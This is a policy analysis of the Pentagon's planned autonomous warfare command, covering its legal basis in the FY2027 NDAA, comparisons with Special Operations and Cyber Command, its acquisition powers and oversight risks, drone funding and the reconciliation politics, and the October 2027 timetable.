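| Where does its money appear? | In a separate category of the defense budget and the Pentagon's multi-year spending plan |
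| Who judges whether the equipment works? | RASCOM's commander is the main authority for operational testing, alongside the Pentagon's existing test director |

The rule on regional control has the largest effect of these. Under it, RASCOM could almost never run an operation on its commander's own initiative, and it would usually prepare robotic forces for other commanders to use.

In the Gulf, the Navy's boats could belong to a RASCOM sub-unified command that took its operational orders from Central Command. If an enemy jammed their radio link, RASCOM could buy a replacement directly if a service had already listed a suitable radio at a set price. It could also place an experimental order of up to $20 million for a new design. Someone else would have to place any larger order for a radio that no marketplace carried. Even the Senate's version gives RASCOM only these narrow buying powers,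 and only if the secretary chooses to delegate contracting power to it.

The arrangement resembles AUTOWARCOM's approved mission, but the committee's staff described it as transitional. DefenseScoop quoted a staff member who expected the command to "go fast" and to hand the job of preparing unmanned forces back to the services "sometime in the future". Section 917 sets no date or procedure for this handover. Hegseth, by contrast, has presented AUTOWARCOM as a lasting institution.

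The staff complained mainly about Replicator, which one of them said had bought equipment without a coherent way to form units around it and deliver them to combatant commanders. This helps explain why section 917 has more on component commands and careers than on contracts.

The committee set no deadline for establishing RASCOM, but it wanted a report on the command's progress within 180 days of the NDAA's enactment and then every year for five fiscal years. The reports would cover staffing, training, resources and the schedule for full operational capability. If the NDAA became law in late December 2026, the first report would be due in June 2027, months before AUTOWARCOM is supposed to begin work.

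### The House bill and the final text

The House Armed Services Committee's bill contained no matching provision for a robotic command, though it did require the Pentagon to update its policies on artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons. The committee's chairman, Mike Rogers, and senior Democrat, Adam Smith, introduced the bill on 13 May (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), and the committee adopted it on 5 June by 44 votes to 12. Federal Budget IQ's *FY27 NDAA Highlights* concluded that negotiators from the two chambers would have to settle the difference over the command.

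The Senate bill then stalled. On 14 July senators voted 50 to 46 to move towards debating it, short of the 60 votes needed, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784*. Republican leaders tried several more times that month to bring it up. The dispute was over the whole bill, so the vote is poor evidence of what senators think about RASCOM.

On 8 December the House Armed Services Committee released the final text of the FY2027 NDAA, a 4,110-page bill negotiated by the House and Senate. Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, reported that the House Rules Committee would take it up the next day. But the Senate wanted to combine the NDAA with other legislation, including a stopgap bill to keep the government open after 11 December. Neither chamber had passed the text when the committee released it.

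The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes test and training corridors for small drones, a framework to make some of those drones work together, and autonomy requirements for unmanned vessels. These measures could all help AUTOWARCOM, but none depends on a new command. Smith's report, which is mostly about the Space Force, leaves open whether the negotiators kept section 917.

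If the negotiators kept section 917 and the bill becomes law, the Pentagon will have a legal framework for a robotic command and may have to reconcile it with Hegseth's plan. The differences include the name, which would be RASCOM under section 917, and the $20 million limit, which could prove tighter than any Hegseth would impose through delegation. If the negotiators dropped the section, Trump can still establish AUTOWARCOM under section 161, and West and Strasiser's fallback becomes the main plan.

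Neither outcome would settle the funding. The final bill authorizes $1.15 trillion but leaves out the additional $350 billion that the White House wants through reconciliation, as Carter (2026) also reported in *What's in the $1.15 trillion National Defense Authorization Act?* An authorization bill sets policy and recommends amounts, but an appropriations or reconciliation bill must provide the money.

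The Pentagon's timetable makes some reliance on delegation likely. The November memo gives Project Agincourt until 31 December to confer with Congress on the buying and service-like powers it wants. That deadline is more than three weeks after the final NDAA text appeared, so new requests from those talks would need another bill. The obvious candidate is the fiscal 2028 NDAA. If it becomes law in December, as most recent NDAAs have, it will come about two months after AUTOWARCOM's target date.

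## How the command is meant to buy and field unmanned systems

At Quantico, Hegseth promised AUTOWARCOM "directed manpower, budget, acquisition authorities" and dedicated careers for officers and enlisted personnel, according to Turse (2026) in *Pete Hegseth’s Military of the Future*, an article critical of the plan. The list does not specify how much of each power the command would get. Special Operations Command and Cyber Command already have some of a military service's powers, and both got full control of their budgets only after becoming combatant commands.

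### What Congress gave Special Operations Command

Eight servicemen died in the failed hostage rescue in Iran in April 1980. The soldiers, helicopter pilots and aircrews came from different services and had never rehearsed the whole mission together. Special operations units had similar trouble during the invasion of Grenada in 1983. Senators Sam Nunn and William Cohen argued that the services would keep neglecting special operations, which none of them regarded as its main business. Over the Pentagon's objections, Congress ordered the President to create U.S. Special Operations Command in a defense bill that became law in November 1986, a few weeks after Goldwater-Nichols.

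Section 167 of Title 10 sets out the powers of Special Operations Command. Its commander prepares a budget proposal for special operations forces and controls the spending. The 1986 law also required a separate category for these forces, Major Force Program 11, in the Pentagon's multi-year spending plan, so a military service that is short of money for a destroyer can't easily take it from special operations.

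The commander has the contracting powers of an agency head, so the command can sign its own contracts. An acquisition executive on the commander's staff supervises the purchases and negotiates agreements with any service that buys for the command. These powers cover only "special operations-peculiar" equipment, roughly meaning equipment the rest of the military doesn't need. For example, the Army pays for a standard Chinook helicopter, while the command pays for the extra radar and refuelling gear its crews need for long, low flights at night.

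The commander also trains the assigned forces, runs specialised courses and is responsible for their readiness to fight. The services still recruit, pay and promote personnel, although the commander monitors promotions and coordinates with the services on assignments and retention. Missions normally come under the commander of the region where they take place, which is also the default in the Senate committee's proposal for RASCOM.

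Special Operations Command has its own budget, so if the jammed boats in the Gulf belonged to Navy special operations crews, it could pay for a new radio regardless of the Navy's priorities. Hegseth seems to want a similar arrangement for unmanned systems in general.

Even with a statute, the command had to wait 21 months for control of much of its budget. It opened in April 1987, but the rest of the Pentagon kept that control until January 1989, after Congress legislated again in 1988.

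### Cyber Command's later budget control

Cyber Command began as a sub-unified command under Strategic Command. In December 2016 Congress gave it its own section of Title 10, 167b, worded much like the one for special operations. President Trump ordered it elevated in August 2017, and it became a full combatant command in May 2018.

A 2015 law let the commander of Cyber Command buy up to $75 million worth of cyber equipment and services a year. Most of the money for cyber teams stayed in the military services' budgets until the fiscal 2022 NDAA, in which Congress made the commander responsible for planning and managing the budget of the Cyber Mission Force, the teams that carry out the command's operations. The commander gained full control of the budget with the spending bill of March 2024, almost six years after the command's elevation.

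Cyber Command gained control of the budget but still relies on the services to recruit cyber specialists and provide much of their early training. Complaints about uneven skills and poor retention have continued. Some lawmakers and retired officers want a separate Cyber Force for this reason. AUTOWARCOM could have the same problem if its budget grows quickly while each service runs its robotics careers differently.

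Judging by the earlier commands' record, the Pentagon could open AUTOWARCOM on 1 October 2027 and still wait years for the powers Hegseth has promised. One advantage over those commands is that DRPM-UxS can already approve drone programmes and steer the services' contracts, so the defense secretary could lend the new commander those powers from the start.

### Punaro's case for 1986

Arnold Punaro, a retired Marine Corps major general who worked for Nunn in the Senate in the 1980s, looks to that period for guidance in *The lesson of 1986 for the Pentagon’s new autonomous warfare command* (2026), a commentary distributed by Real Clear Wire. He argues that the technology has changed "but the underlying question is much the same": what the Pentagon should do when a capability becomes central to how the country fights.

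The strongest parallel with special operations is neglect by the services. In the early 1980s, commandos competed for money with ships, tanks and fighter aircraft, and usually lost. Cheap drones have a similar problem because most senior officers made their careers on those larger weapons. A protected budget and a four-star advocate helped special operations forces, and it is reasonable to expect them to give drones some of the same help.

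Officials who buy drones are also studying this precedent. In the article *Lessons for Pentagon Procurement from the Special Operations Enterprise* (2026), Evangelista, who leads drone buying at DRPM-UxS, Teeter and Panter describe acquisition professionals turning to the special operations community as the Pentagon tries to buy hundreds of thousands of unmanned systems.

That number is also a reason for caution. Special Operations Command has about 70,000 people and usually buys in small lots for expert users. It requested about $14 billion for fiscal 2025, while the Pentagon's drone and counter-drone requests for fiscal 2027 total nearly $74 billion, according to Inside Government Contracts. A buyer can quickly learn whether a new radio works by phoning the dozen people who use it, but this is much harder for a drone that every infantry platoon carries.

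The "peculiar" test is even harder to transfer. It works for special operations because most soldiers will never need a commando's equipment. But drones are spreading to ordinary units in every service, so a small quadcopter could count as specialised robotic equipment or as standard infantry kit. AUTOWARCOM would be buying basic equipment for the whole military if the law gave it everything unmanned, but it might control very little if it got only what no service wanted.

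In 1986, Congress confirmed in Goldwater-Nichols that services raise forces and combatant commands use them, but a few weeks later it made an exception for one small community. An exception for unmanned systems would be far larger and would probably grow as more equipment became unmanned.

### "Warfighting acquisition"

Hegseth used the phrase "warfighting acquisition" before he announced AUTOWARCOM. In November 2025 he issued a memo on transforming the Warfighting Acquisition System, his name for the Pentagon's entire process for buying weapons. Dumbacher, Horowitz and Kahn describe its main changes in *Time to Accept Risk in Defense Acquisitions*. Companies would compete more often, executives would manage groups of programmes and shift money between them, and offices would use more fast contracts such as other transaction agreements.

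At Quantico, Hegseth described a narrower experiment called Project Agincourt, which Vincent reported is meant to prototype "warfighting acquisition, not just acquisition that happens at the Pentagon". The project would try out the short revision cycles he wants for AUTOWARCOM. He named it after the 1415 battle in which an outnumbered English army with longbows beat French knights in armour, although Vincent noted that France went on to win the war.

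West and Strasiser described the model in an open letter to the joint force and industry on 21 October. They promised to judge it by how long it takes to get from an operational problem to a fielded solution that can scale, and to give less weight to paperwork milestones. They also wrote that "urgency does not excuse imprecision", according to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), a news summary of the letter.

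Time to a solution is a sensible measure, but it depends on who decides that a problem is solved. A team under pressure to show fast results could pick easy problems, or count a radio as fielded when the first boat receives it. The requirement that solutions scale offers some protection against this.

There is also a tension between Hegseth's aim of pushing decisions out to units and his plan to gather drone programmes under a single headquarters. The two can fit together if the headquarters sets common standards and negotiates prices, and the units choose what to order. But someone must decide when a local fix becomes standard equipment. If boat crews in the Gulf and the Pacific choose different radios, each radio may suit its own crews but cause problems when the two groups have to operate together.

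### From a jammed radio to a fleet-wide fix

If the boats in the Gulf needed new radio hardware because a software update couldn't defeat the jamming, the Navy would ordinarily start by writing a formal requirement. Larger joint needs also went through a Pentagon review called the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, which Hegseth's reform plan would abolish, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site. The Navy would then have to find the money, and the Pentagon starts building each budget about two years before the spending begins. A programme office would hold a competition, test the winning radio and seek approval for production.

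The Pentagon also has an emergency route, in which a combatant commander submits an urgent operational need. Once the Joint Staff validates it, the department tries to field a solution within two years. This route is the fairer comparison for a unit under attack, but two years is still a long time if the enemy can retune its jammers in a few weeks.

Under warfighting acquisition, the same problem would go through fewer offices. Parts of the route already exist, while others are so far only aims:

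| Step | Planned route for the radio | Already in place | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | The crews take the problem straight to engineers | DAWG has paired some operators with engineers | Every front-line unit can do this |
| Redesign | Engineers and a manufacturer build a new radio link | Offices can use fast contracts for prototypes | Short, repeated cycles of revision |
| Trial | The unit tries the radio on its own boats | Colonels and Navy captains can buy and test small drones | Trials in combat where feasible |
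| Purchase | The unit orders more from an online marketplace | DRPM-UxS manages the marketplaces | Units control more of the money |
| Wider fielding | Other boat units receive the radio | DRPM-UxS can approve production and direct the services' spending | One command runs the whole cycle |

The evidence for the first two steps comes mainly from officials describing their own work, such as Marks's testimony on DAWG. Vincent reported in *U.S. military debuts new Task Force Easy* (2026) that the military introduced Task Force Easy in October to pursue "adaptation dominance" in drone technology. It may become a working example of the cycle, though a task force can carry out the cycle without a new combatant command.

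The purchase step has been tried only on a small scale. JIATF-401, the counter-drone task force, opened an online marketplace where approved buyers can order equipment from several companies. Early on, it had handled a handful of drone orders and was still "largely in testing with administrators", according to an official quoted in the newsletter *Headlines*. The official also said users were enthusiastic and companies found it easy to join. These are good signs for an ordering website but little evidence of whether it can supply a unit in combat.

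Units also need money to buy from a marketplace. If the boat unit has no funds for radios, its commander still has to ask the Navy. Hegseth's 2025 reforms included a Joint Acceleration Reserve, a pool of money for getting promising equipment into use quickly. Dumbacher and colleagues noted that Congress has been sceptical of such funds in the past, because appropriators prefer to know in advance what they are paying for. Shephard's *US Pentagon pushes for major reform of defence acquisition system* reports that the Pentagon has asked Congress for new contracting authorities, which suggests that officials don't think existing law gives them enough freedom.

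Wider fielding is probably the hardest step. A talented engineer and a cooperative crew can produce one good radio, but fielding several thousand requires a factory, spare parts, training for new crews and a budget that lasts longer than the emergency. The services do this work now, and whoever does it under AUTOWARCOM will have to do it at least as well. The letter promises a "scalable" solution but doesn't specify how this work will be done.

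### Warnings of waste and conflicts of interest

Turse argued in The Intercept on 8 October that the Pentagon had designed the command's purchasing powers to thwart effective oversight. A former Pentagon official told him to "expect a fiasco financially". Another expected internal resistance and inertia to hold back both AUTOWARCOM and Project Meridian, the study of future warfare.

Gabe Murphy of the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense went further, telling Turse that "by Secretary Hegseth's own admission" the command's purpose was to cut out oversight by using untested autonomous weapons in combat. This overstates what Hegseth admitted. He wants to move money and decisions closer to units and to try weapons in battle where feasible. Both could weaken oversight, but he presented them as ways to adapt faster.

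The two officials identified a real weakness in the plan. When many small units buy equipment under fast contracts, auditors have more transactions to follow and less paperwork for each. But both officials spoke anonymously, and their warnings are predictions about a headquarters that has not yet spent anything.

The complaint about conflicts of interest is more concrete, because Musk and Luckey are leading Project Meridian and their companies sell to the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Hegseth's Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), a summary of Turse's article, lists an Army deal for Luckey's Anduril that could be worth $20 billion. It also lists work on the Golden Dome missile defence project for both Anduril and Musk's SpaceX. MITRE, the nonprofit that coordinates the study, named 17 other board members, including a co-founder of the software company Palantir and Francis "Bing" West,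 a former assistant secretary of defense who is Owen West's father.

Project Meridian is separate from AUTOWARCOM and awards no contracts. Its leaders have until 28 January 2027 to identify the capabilities that American forces will need in subjects including autonomy, robotics and artificial intelligence. *Headlines* also listed Anduril among the companies already offering products on JIATF-401's marketplace, which is part of the portfolio West now runs. Luckey is therefore advising on what the military should want while his company sells some of it. Even if his advice is honest, it could favour the kinds of weapon that Anduril makes, because he presumably founded the company believing they were the right ones.

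Federal ethics law may not do much about this. It bars government employees, including temporary advisers with government appointments, from taking part in particular matters that affect their own finances. A contract award is a particular matter, but a broad study of future warfare may well not be. The rule also covers the study's leaders only if they hold government appointments. Disclosure would help more. Hegseth has promised a public report with a classified annex, so readers could compare the public recommendations with the companies' products, but they could not do the same for recommendations in the annex.

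### The Pentagon's argument for speed

Bot Mutiny reports that Hegseth's office did not reply to The Intercept's questions. The closest thing to an answer is his November 2025 argument for his wider reforms: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Acquisition risk is the chance of wasting money on something that doesn't work well, and operational risk is the chance that troops will fight without something they need. Hegseth said he would rather give troops an "85 percent solution" now than wait for a perfect one that never arrives.

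A spokesperson for JIATF-401 made the same case after Hegseth issued a new counter-drone directive in October, saying the task force "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy" (Vincent, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, 2026). Oliverio's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) also presents AUTOWARCOM as a response to a buying system that can't keep pace with technology.

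Dumbacher and colleagues largely accept this argument. In their view, the existing system limits fraud fairly well but raises costs and slows deliveries, and China's rapid production has made that tradeoff unacceptable. They also warn that the reforms could go too far if companies deliver equipment quickly but troops can't use it. Keeping at least two suppliers for each product could also raise costs. New firms such as Anduril and SpaceX could pick up the old contractors' habits if the Pentagon rewards them the same way.

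The argument for speed is strongest for cheap equipment with a short life. If a drone costing, say, $2,000 fails, the unit can stop ordering it, and the loss is small. The argument is much weaker for a large contract that ties thousands of units to one company's software, because the Pentagon can't replace that software in a few weeks. The need for speed also doesn't explain why executives of defence companies should lead a study of what the Pentagon will need.

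### The checks that would remain

AUTOWARCOM would be subject to the normal system of audits. The Pentagon's inspector general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, could both investigate its contracts. The department's yearly financial audit would also cover the command's accounts. These checks have weaknesses. Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025, and the department failed every full audit from 2018 to 2025.

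Fast contracts reduce outside review of awards, which is an important check. A company that loses an ordinary competition can protest to the GAO, which may recommend that the agency reconsider the award. With other transaction agreements, the GAO generally reviews only whether the agency was entitled to use that kind of agreement. A losing radio manufacturer would have a harder time getting anyone outside the Pentagon to examine how officials chose the winner.

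Congress would also receive less detailed information about many drones than it does about ships and fighters. The Pentagon must send Congress regular cost reports on its most expensive programmes and review any of them whose unit costs rise far above the estimate. Hegseth left the existing programmes of this kind out of the DRPM-UxS portfolio. A new drone programme could become large enough to fall under these rules, but the Pentagon might spend just as much across 20 smaller programmes without having to file the reports.

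West's office has some influence over the checks on its own purchases. The June memo lets the DRPM-UxS manager act as the senior procurement official when necessary, and officials at that level approve some of the larger fast contracts. The manager could therefore have to both buy quickly and decide when a purchase needs more care. Hegseth could avoid this by leaving those approvals with someone outside the office.

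In section 167, Congress paired Special Operations Command's buying powers with extra supervision. The commander's staff must include an inspector general who audits the command's contracts. An assistant secretary of defense, a Senate-confirmed civilian, also supervises the command's administration, much as the Secretary of the Navy does for the Navy. Congress could require both in a similar law for AUTOWARCOM, but if Hegseth delegates the buying powers himself, he can decide whether to add either one.

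## The money, the people and the timetable to October 2027

Hegseth can lend AUTOWARCOM buying powers, but only Congress can provide new money. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked for nearly $74 billion for drones and counter-drone systems in fiscal 2027, the budget year that began on 1 October. About $54 billion of that was for DAWG, the drone office inside Special Operations Command. Hegseth was still planning a sub-unified command when the Pentagon made this request, five months before the Quantico speech, so the request can't have included the cost of a new four-star headquarters.

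### A 240-fold increase

DAWG's budget the year before was $225.9 million, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Signals New Autonomous Warfare Sub-Unified Command*. The Pentagon was asking for roughly 240 times as much. Published figures for the request range from $53.6 billion to $54.6 billion. The lower figure is the amount in the reconciliation bill, and the remaining $1 billion is presumably in the regular budget.

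The multiple is correct but misleading, since DAWG started from almost nothing because the services were buying most of the Pentagon's drones. Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the $74 billion would triple spending on autonomous warfare, which implies that earlier spending was about $25 billion. If the two totals cover the same programmes, nearly all the growth would go through DAWG.

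Todd Harrison, a budget analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon’s $350 Billion Reconciliation Request* that the Pentagon planned to spread DAWG's $53.6 billion over five years.

| DAWG's money | Amount | Multiple of fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 | $225.9 million | 1 |
| Fiscal 2027 request | $53.6 billion to $54.6 billion | About 240 |
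| The $53.6 billion spread evenly over five years | About $10.7 billion a year | About 47 |
| Addition in the Senate's fiscal 2027 spending bill | $3 billion | About 13 |

Most of the request is for equipment. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, breaks the $53.6 billion down into $16.9 billion for buying unmanned systems, $14.4 billion for defences against them and $13.5 billion for contested logistics (supplying troops while an enemy attacks the supply lines). The rest is $4.5 billion for software that lets machines work together and $4.3 billion for "institutional systems and personnel".

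Hegseth told an Army conference on 14 October that the Pentagon would be dealing with hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones this year and millions in later years. The prices make this plausible. The Army expects about 340,000 small drones for $1 billion, or roughly $2,900 each, and at that price $16.9 billion would buy more than five million. The actual number would be lower, because DAWG also works on larger, more expensive drones.

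At the same conference Hegseth asked for about $50 billion through reconciliation. This is probably the same money as the $53.6 billion. Air & Space Forces Magazine found that sum in the reconciliation part of the budget documents, and a second request of that size would have taken the Pentagon's total for drones well above $100 billion. Oliverio treats the two as separate and cautions that the budget request does not show they are the same.

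### The cost of the headquarters

The Pentagon has not published a price for the headquarters itself. The closest item in the request is the $4.3 billion for institutional systems and personnel, but it covers much more than one command's staff. As an illustration, a headquarters of 1,000 people costing $200,000 each would need $200 million a year, less than half of one percent of the Pentagon's request for DAWG. A new building would cost extra, and Congress funds military construction in a different spending bill.

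Myers reported that the start-up money, too, was to come from the reconciliation bill. If so, the Pentagon has tied a fairly small expense to a very large one that may not be funded. Without the bill, it could probably still open a modest headquarters by moving existing funds and borrowing staff, within the limits Congress sets, but it could not buy millions of drones that way.

### The reconciliation bill in late November

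The Pentagon requested $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027. It sought $1.15 trillion through the regular spending process and $350 billion, including nearly all of DAWG's new money, through reconciliation, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026). Reconciliation requires both chambers to adopt a budget resolution and then pass the bill itself. With Democrats opposed, House Republican leaders could lose only one or two votes and still pass it.

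In June the Republican senators who chair the Appropriations Committee and its defense subcommittee said they didn't expect the plan to happen. In July House Republicans proposed a much smaller package with $60 billion for defense, and the House adopted the budget resolution for it by two votes. Senate Republicans then put off their own resolution until the autumn, after a late-night meeting and a phone call with Trump (Roll Call, *Republicans punt budget for reconciliation package into the fall*, 2026). The Senate did not vote on a resolution before the November elections (Mesa, *Trump pushes $350B military bill*, 2026).

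Republicans lost those elections, and Democrats will control the House from January. Trump responded on 12 November by urging Senate Republicans to move the full package "IMMEDIATELY". According to *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey, 2026), Hegseth called the weeks before the handover "critically important" for the department's funding and described $350 billion as a minimum.

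A week later, House Republicans said the package had no chance without matching spending cuts, and Jodey Arrington, the outgoing chairman of the House Budget Committee, didn't believe it had the votes (Santaliz, 2026, *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0*). The House had 16 working days left, and its leaders had just cancelled a procedural vote because 14 Republicans were absent. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, still called reconciliation an "option" but wanted to explore a deal with Democrats.

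Mike Rogers, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, was blunter, saying the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" and that any smaller one would have to address the shortfall in the defense budget left by operations in Venezuela and Iran (Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026)). Rogers leads the committee that writes the House's defense policy bill, so his doubts carry more weight than those of a Republican who mainly wants to cut spending. His remark is also bad news for drone funding, because a bill with $60 billion for defense could not provide $53.6 billion for DAWG and also replace the missiles fired at Iran.

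Even if Congress passed a new reconciliation bill, the money might come too late for October 2027. Congress passed one with money for the Pentagon in July 2025, and the Pentagon then took seven months to produce a spending plan, Defense One reported. If it took as long after a bill passed at the end of December 2026, the plan would appear at the end of July 2027, two months before AUTOWARCOM is supposed to begin work.

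### What Congress may provide instead

The Senate Appropriations Committee has offered a smaller but more dependable sum. Its spending bill, released in November, moves nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into the regular budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the bill, lists $6.2 billion for drone and counter-drone work, including an extra $3 billion for DAWG and an extra $2 billion for JIATF-401, the counter-drone task force. (The $6.2 billion is not directly comparable with the $74 billion, which adds up every related line in the Pentagon's budget.)

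$3 billion would be about 13 times DAWG's previous budget and a little over a quarter of one year's share of the five-year plan. DAWG could expand considerably with that much, but it could not build the arsenal Hegseth described. The committee also spread the drone money across the military services. If the Navy's boats needed a new radio, the money would be in a Navy account, and West's office would have to direct the Navy to spend it.

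The Senate Appropriations Committee mainly objects to one-time money. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that companies invest in factories when they can see steady orders ahead, and that reconciliation gives them the opposite. It calls the request to start multiyear missile contracts with one-time funds "at best, a contradiction in terms". The committee also found that the Pentagon had committed only half of the money from the 2025 reconciliation bill almost a year after Congress passed it.

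Hegseth, by contrast, describes the $50 billion as a one-time investment to speed up development and production. That makes some sense for machine tools and assembly lines, which a company buys once, but less for drones. Hegseth reclassified small drones as consumables in 2025, and a unit that uses up its drones this year will need more next year. The committee's argument is more persuasive, at least for an institution that Hegseth wants to last.

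The Pentagon has other ways to find money. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, suggested in June that it could give up some advanced, expensive ("exquisite") weapons to pay for cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg (2026), in *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). Harrison thought the department could ask for $10 billion this year, leave the rest for later and "not really change their plan at all". Congress could also put some drone money into a separate bill for Iran war costs.

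Lawmakers must agree to each of these. Byron Callan, an analyst at Capital Alpha Partners, doubted that drones would do well in the bargaining. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that programmes like DAWG's "don't employ a lot of people who vote", while the production lines for older weapons are spread over several large states. Michael's trade would take work away from those lines.

### Project Agincourt's two leaders

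The team preparing the command does not have to wait for the bill. West is the chief executive of Project Agincourt, and Strasiser is the chief operating officer. Strasiser developed drones at the Naval Special Warfare Development Group, the SEAL unit often known as SEAL Team Six, where his work included systems that fit inside shipping containers. Hegseth told the team to work directly with Congress and the Joint Staff.

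Neither man has the rank to give orders to a four-star officer, yet the memo they issued on 30 November went to senior Pentagon leaders, combatant commanders and the directors of defense agencies. Their influence comes from reporting directly to Hegseth, so a service that dislikes one of their instructions has to assume that he backs it. This is a fast way to run a one-year project, but it depends on Hegseth remaining in office and interested.

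### Component commands and careers in robotics

Most of AUTOWARCOM's people would belong to the services. Myers and Tucker reported in October that Hegseth plans to have each service set up a component command. That would mean several new headquarters below the main one, each needing a commander, a staff and some units. The Navy's units might include the boat crews from the Gulf.

The Army has a head start because it is already setting up the Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (FASCOM). Myers (2026) reports in *Army's new command plans to streamline autonomous warfare acquisition* that the command also plans to streamline how the Army buys autonomous systems. West's office has the same task for the whole military. The two could divide the work, with FASCOM running Army programmes under common standards, or they could end up each having to approve the same purchase.

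Under the November memo, Project Agincourt is to direct the services on "career fields and ratings" for robotics. A career field is a specialty in which someone can train, serve and be promoted over many years, and a rating is a Navy enlisted occupation. The Navy created a rating for robotics specialists in 2024. Without a dedicated career path, a sailor who has spent three years learning to run unmanned boats may have to return to an ordinary ship's department to be promoted, and the next crew has to learn the work from the beginning.

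New career fields will give the command few experienced specialists when it opens in October 2027. A service can publish a new specialty within months, but it needs years to turn recruits into experienced petty officers and sergeants. AUTOWARCOM's first experts would nearly all be people who, like Strasiser, trained for something else and moved into drones. The services also have to agree on what the specialists should know. If the Army trains drone mechanics and the Navy trains drone operators, a joint unit may have too many of one and too few of the other.

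### Where the troops would come from

Myers warned in October that funding and force-structure issues could hinder the command. Force structure means the number and kinds of units a service has. Congress limits the total number of people in each service every year, so a service that wants a new drone unit normally has to shrink something else or get permission to grow.

Transferring existing drone units would be quickest. It would give AUTOWARCOM trained crews without adding anyone to the payroll, but the military as a whole would gain no drone crews, and Central Command would have reason to object if it lost control of its drone boats during a conflict with Iran. Converting other units would take longer. A service might close a helicopter squadron and retrain its people, but the squadron's supporters in the service and in Congress would oppose the closure.

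Growth would be the easiest option for the services to accept. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the NDAA would have added 40,100 active-duty troops, including 15,000 soldiers, 12,000 sailors and 8,900 airmen, according to the Association of Defense Communities' *What’s in HASC’s NDAA* (2026). But the committee adopted that bill in June, well before Hegseth announced AUTOWARCOM, and the services have many other uses for the people. The Marine Corps, which has worked on small attack drones, would have received only 1,400. Raising the limit on troop numbers also only permits a service to grow, and the service still has to find recruits and the money to pay them.

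The headquarters is easier to staff. DAWG, JIATF-401 and DRPM-UxS already employ people who know the subject, and AUTOWARCOM could absorb many of them. Hegseth's June memo left the staff of DAWG and JIATF-401 with their existing headquarters, so he would have to transfer them, and Special Operations Command and the Army would lose the posts. Generals and admirals may be harder to find, since the component commands would presumably need several while Hegseth is trying to cut the number of generals and admirals by a fifth. The size of the base he promised at Quantico, for 15,000 to 20,000 troops, does not indicate the size of the command.

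One-time money is also poorly suited to salaries. A reconciliation bill could pay for a headquarters' computers, furniture and even its first staff, but the Pentagon would need regular appropriations to keep those people.

### The deadlines in the November memo

West and Strasiser's one-page memo turned Hegseth's one-year goal into a short list of dates, which Vincent published on 2 December.

| Deadline | Task | Position in early December 2026 |
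|---|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send implementation guidance to the joint force, and direct the services on robotics careers | Date passed, outcome unclear |
| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress on buying powers and service-like authorities | Still ahead |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate the commander | Still ahead |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability | Still ahead |

Only the first deadline has passed. It came four days after the memo, so the team had probably already drafted the guidance and the orders on careers. Both are internal, and the public learned of the memo through a leak, so a lack of news about them would not mean the team was late.

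The December deadlines require activity more than results. The team can meet the congressional deadline by holding meetings, even if lawmakers refuse all its requests. The memo includes delegation by Hegseth as a fallback. The services could receive orders on robotics careers by 4 December and take another year to carry them out.

The January deadline matters more because it should produce a candidate. The Pentagon only has to send Trump its choice by then, since the President formally makes the nomination, and he could take some weeks to decide. The nomination would then go to the new Senate, which convenes in early January. Santaliz writes only about a change of control in the House, while Mesa refers to Democrats taking control of Congress. If Democrats also control the Senate, they will decide when the nominee gets a hearing and could use it to ask about funding, contract oversight and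 the rules for autonomous weapons.

Vincent reports no milestones in the nearly nine months between the January and October deadlines, when most of the hard work falls. The Senate has to confirm the commander, Hegseth has to assign forces, the services have to set up their components, and someone has to choose a location and fill the staff positions. The timetable is therefore most precise about the easiest steps. The memo may simply be too short for more detail, and West and Strasiser may have a fuller plan that has not leaked.

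Mark Cancian of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reviewed this and Hegseth's other recent initiatives in October in *Reshaping Defense* (2026). He found bipartisan support for some and opposition to others, but concluded that "all face a long process".

### What initial capability would mean

The target date for initial operational capability is 1 October 2027. Full operational capability, when a command can do all of its tasks, would come later, and Vincent reports no date for it.

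A command's leaders and the Pentagon largely choose which basic tasks a headquarters must be able to do to reach the initial stage. AUTOWARCOM could plausibly qualify with a commander, a few hundred staff and control of the DRPM-UxS portfolio, since West's office already does much of that work. It could do so without any boat or drone units ready to fight. The October date is therefore achievable even if Congress provides little money, and meeting it would be weak evidence that the command works.

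A more demanding definition would require AUTOWARCOM to show that it can do something the current offices can't. It might, for example, start with the Gulf crews' jammed radio and put a working replacement on every boat, using its own people and budget. That would need units, contracts and money by the summer of 2027, and the present state of the budget makes all three doubtful.

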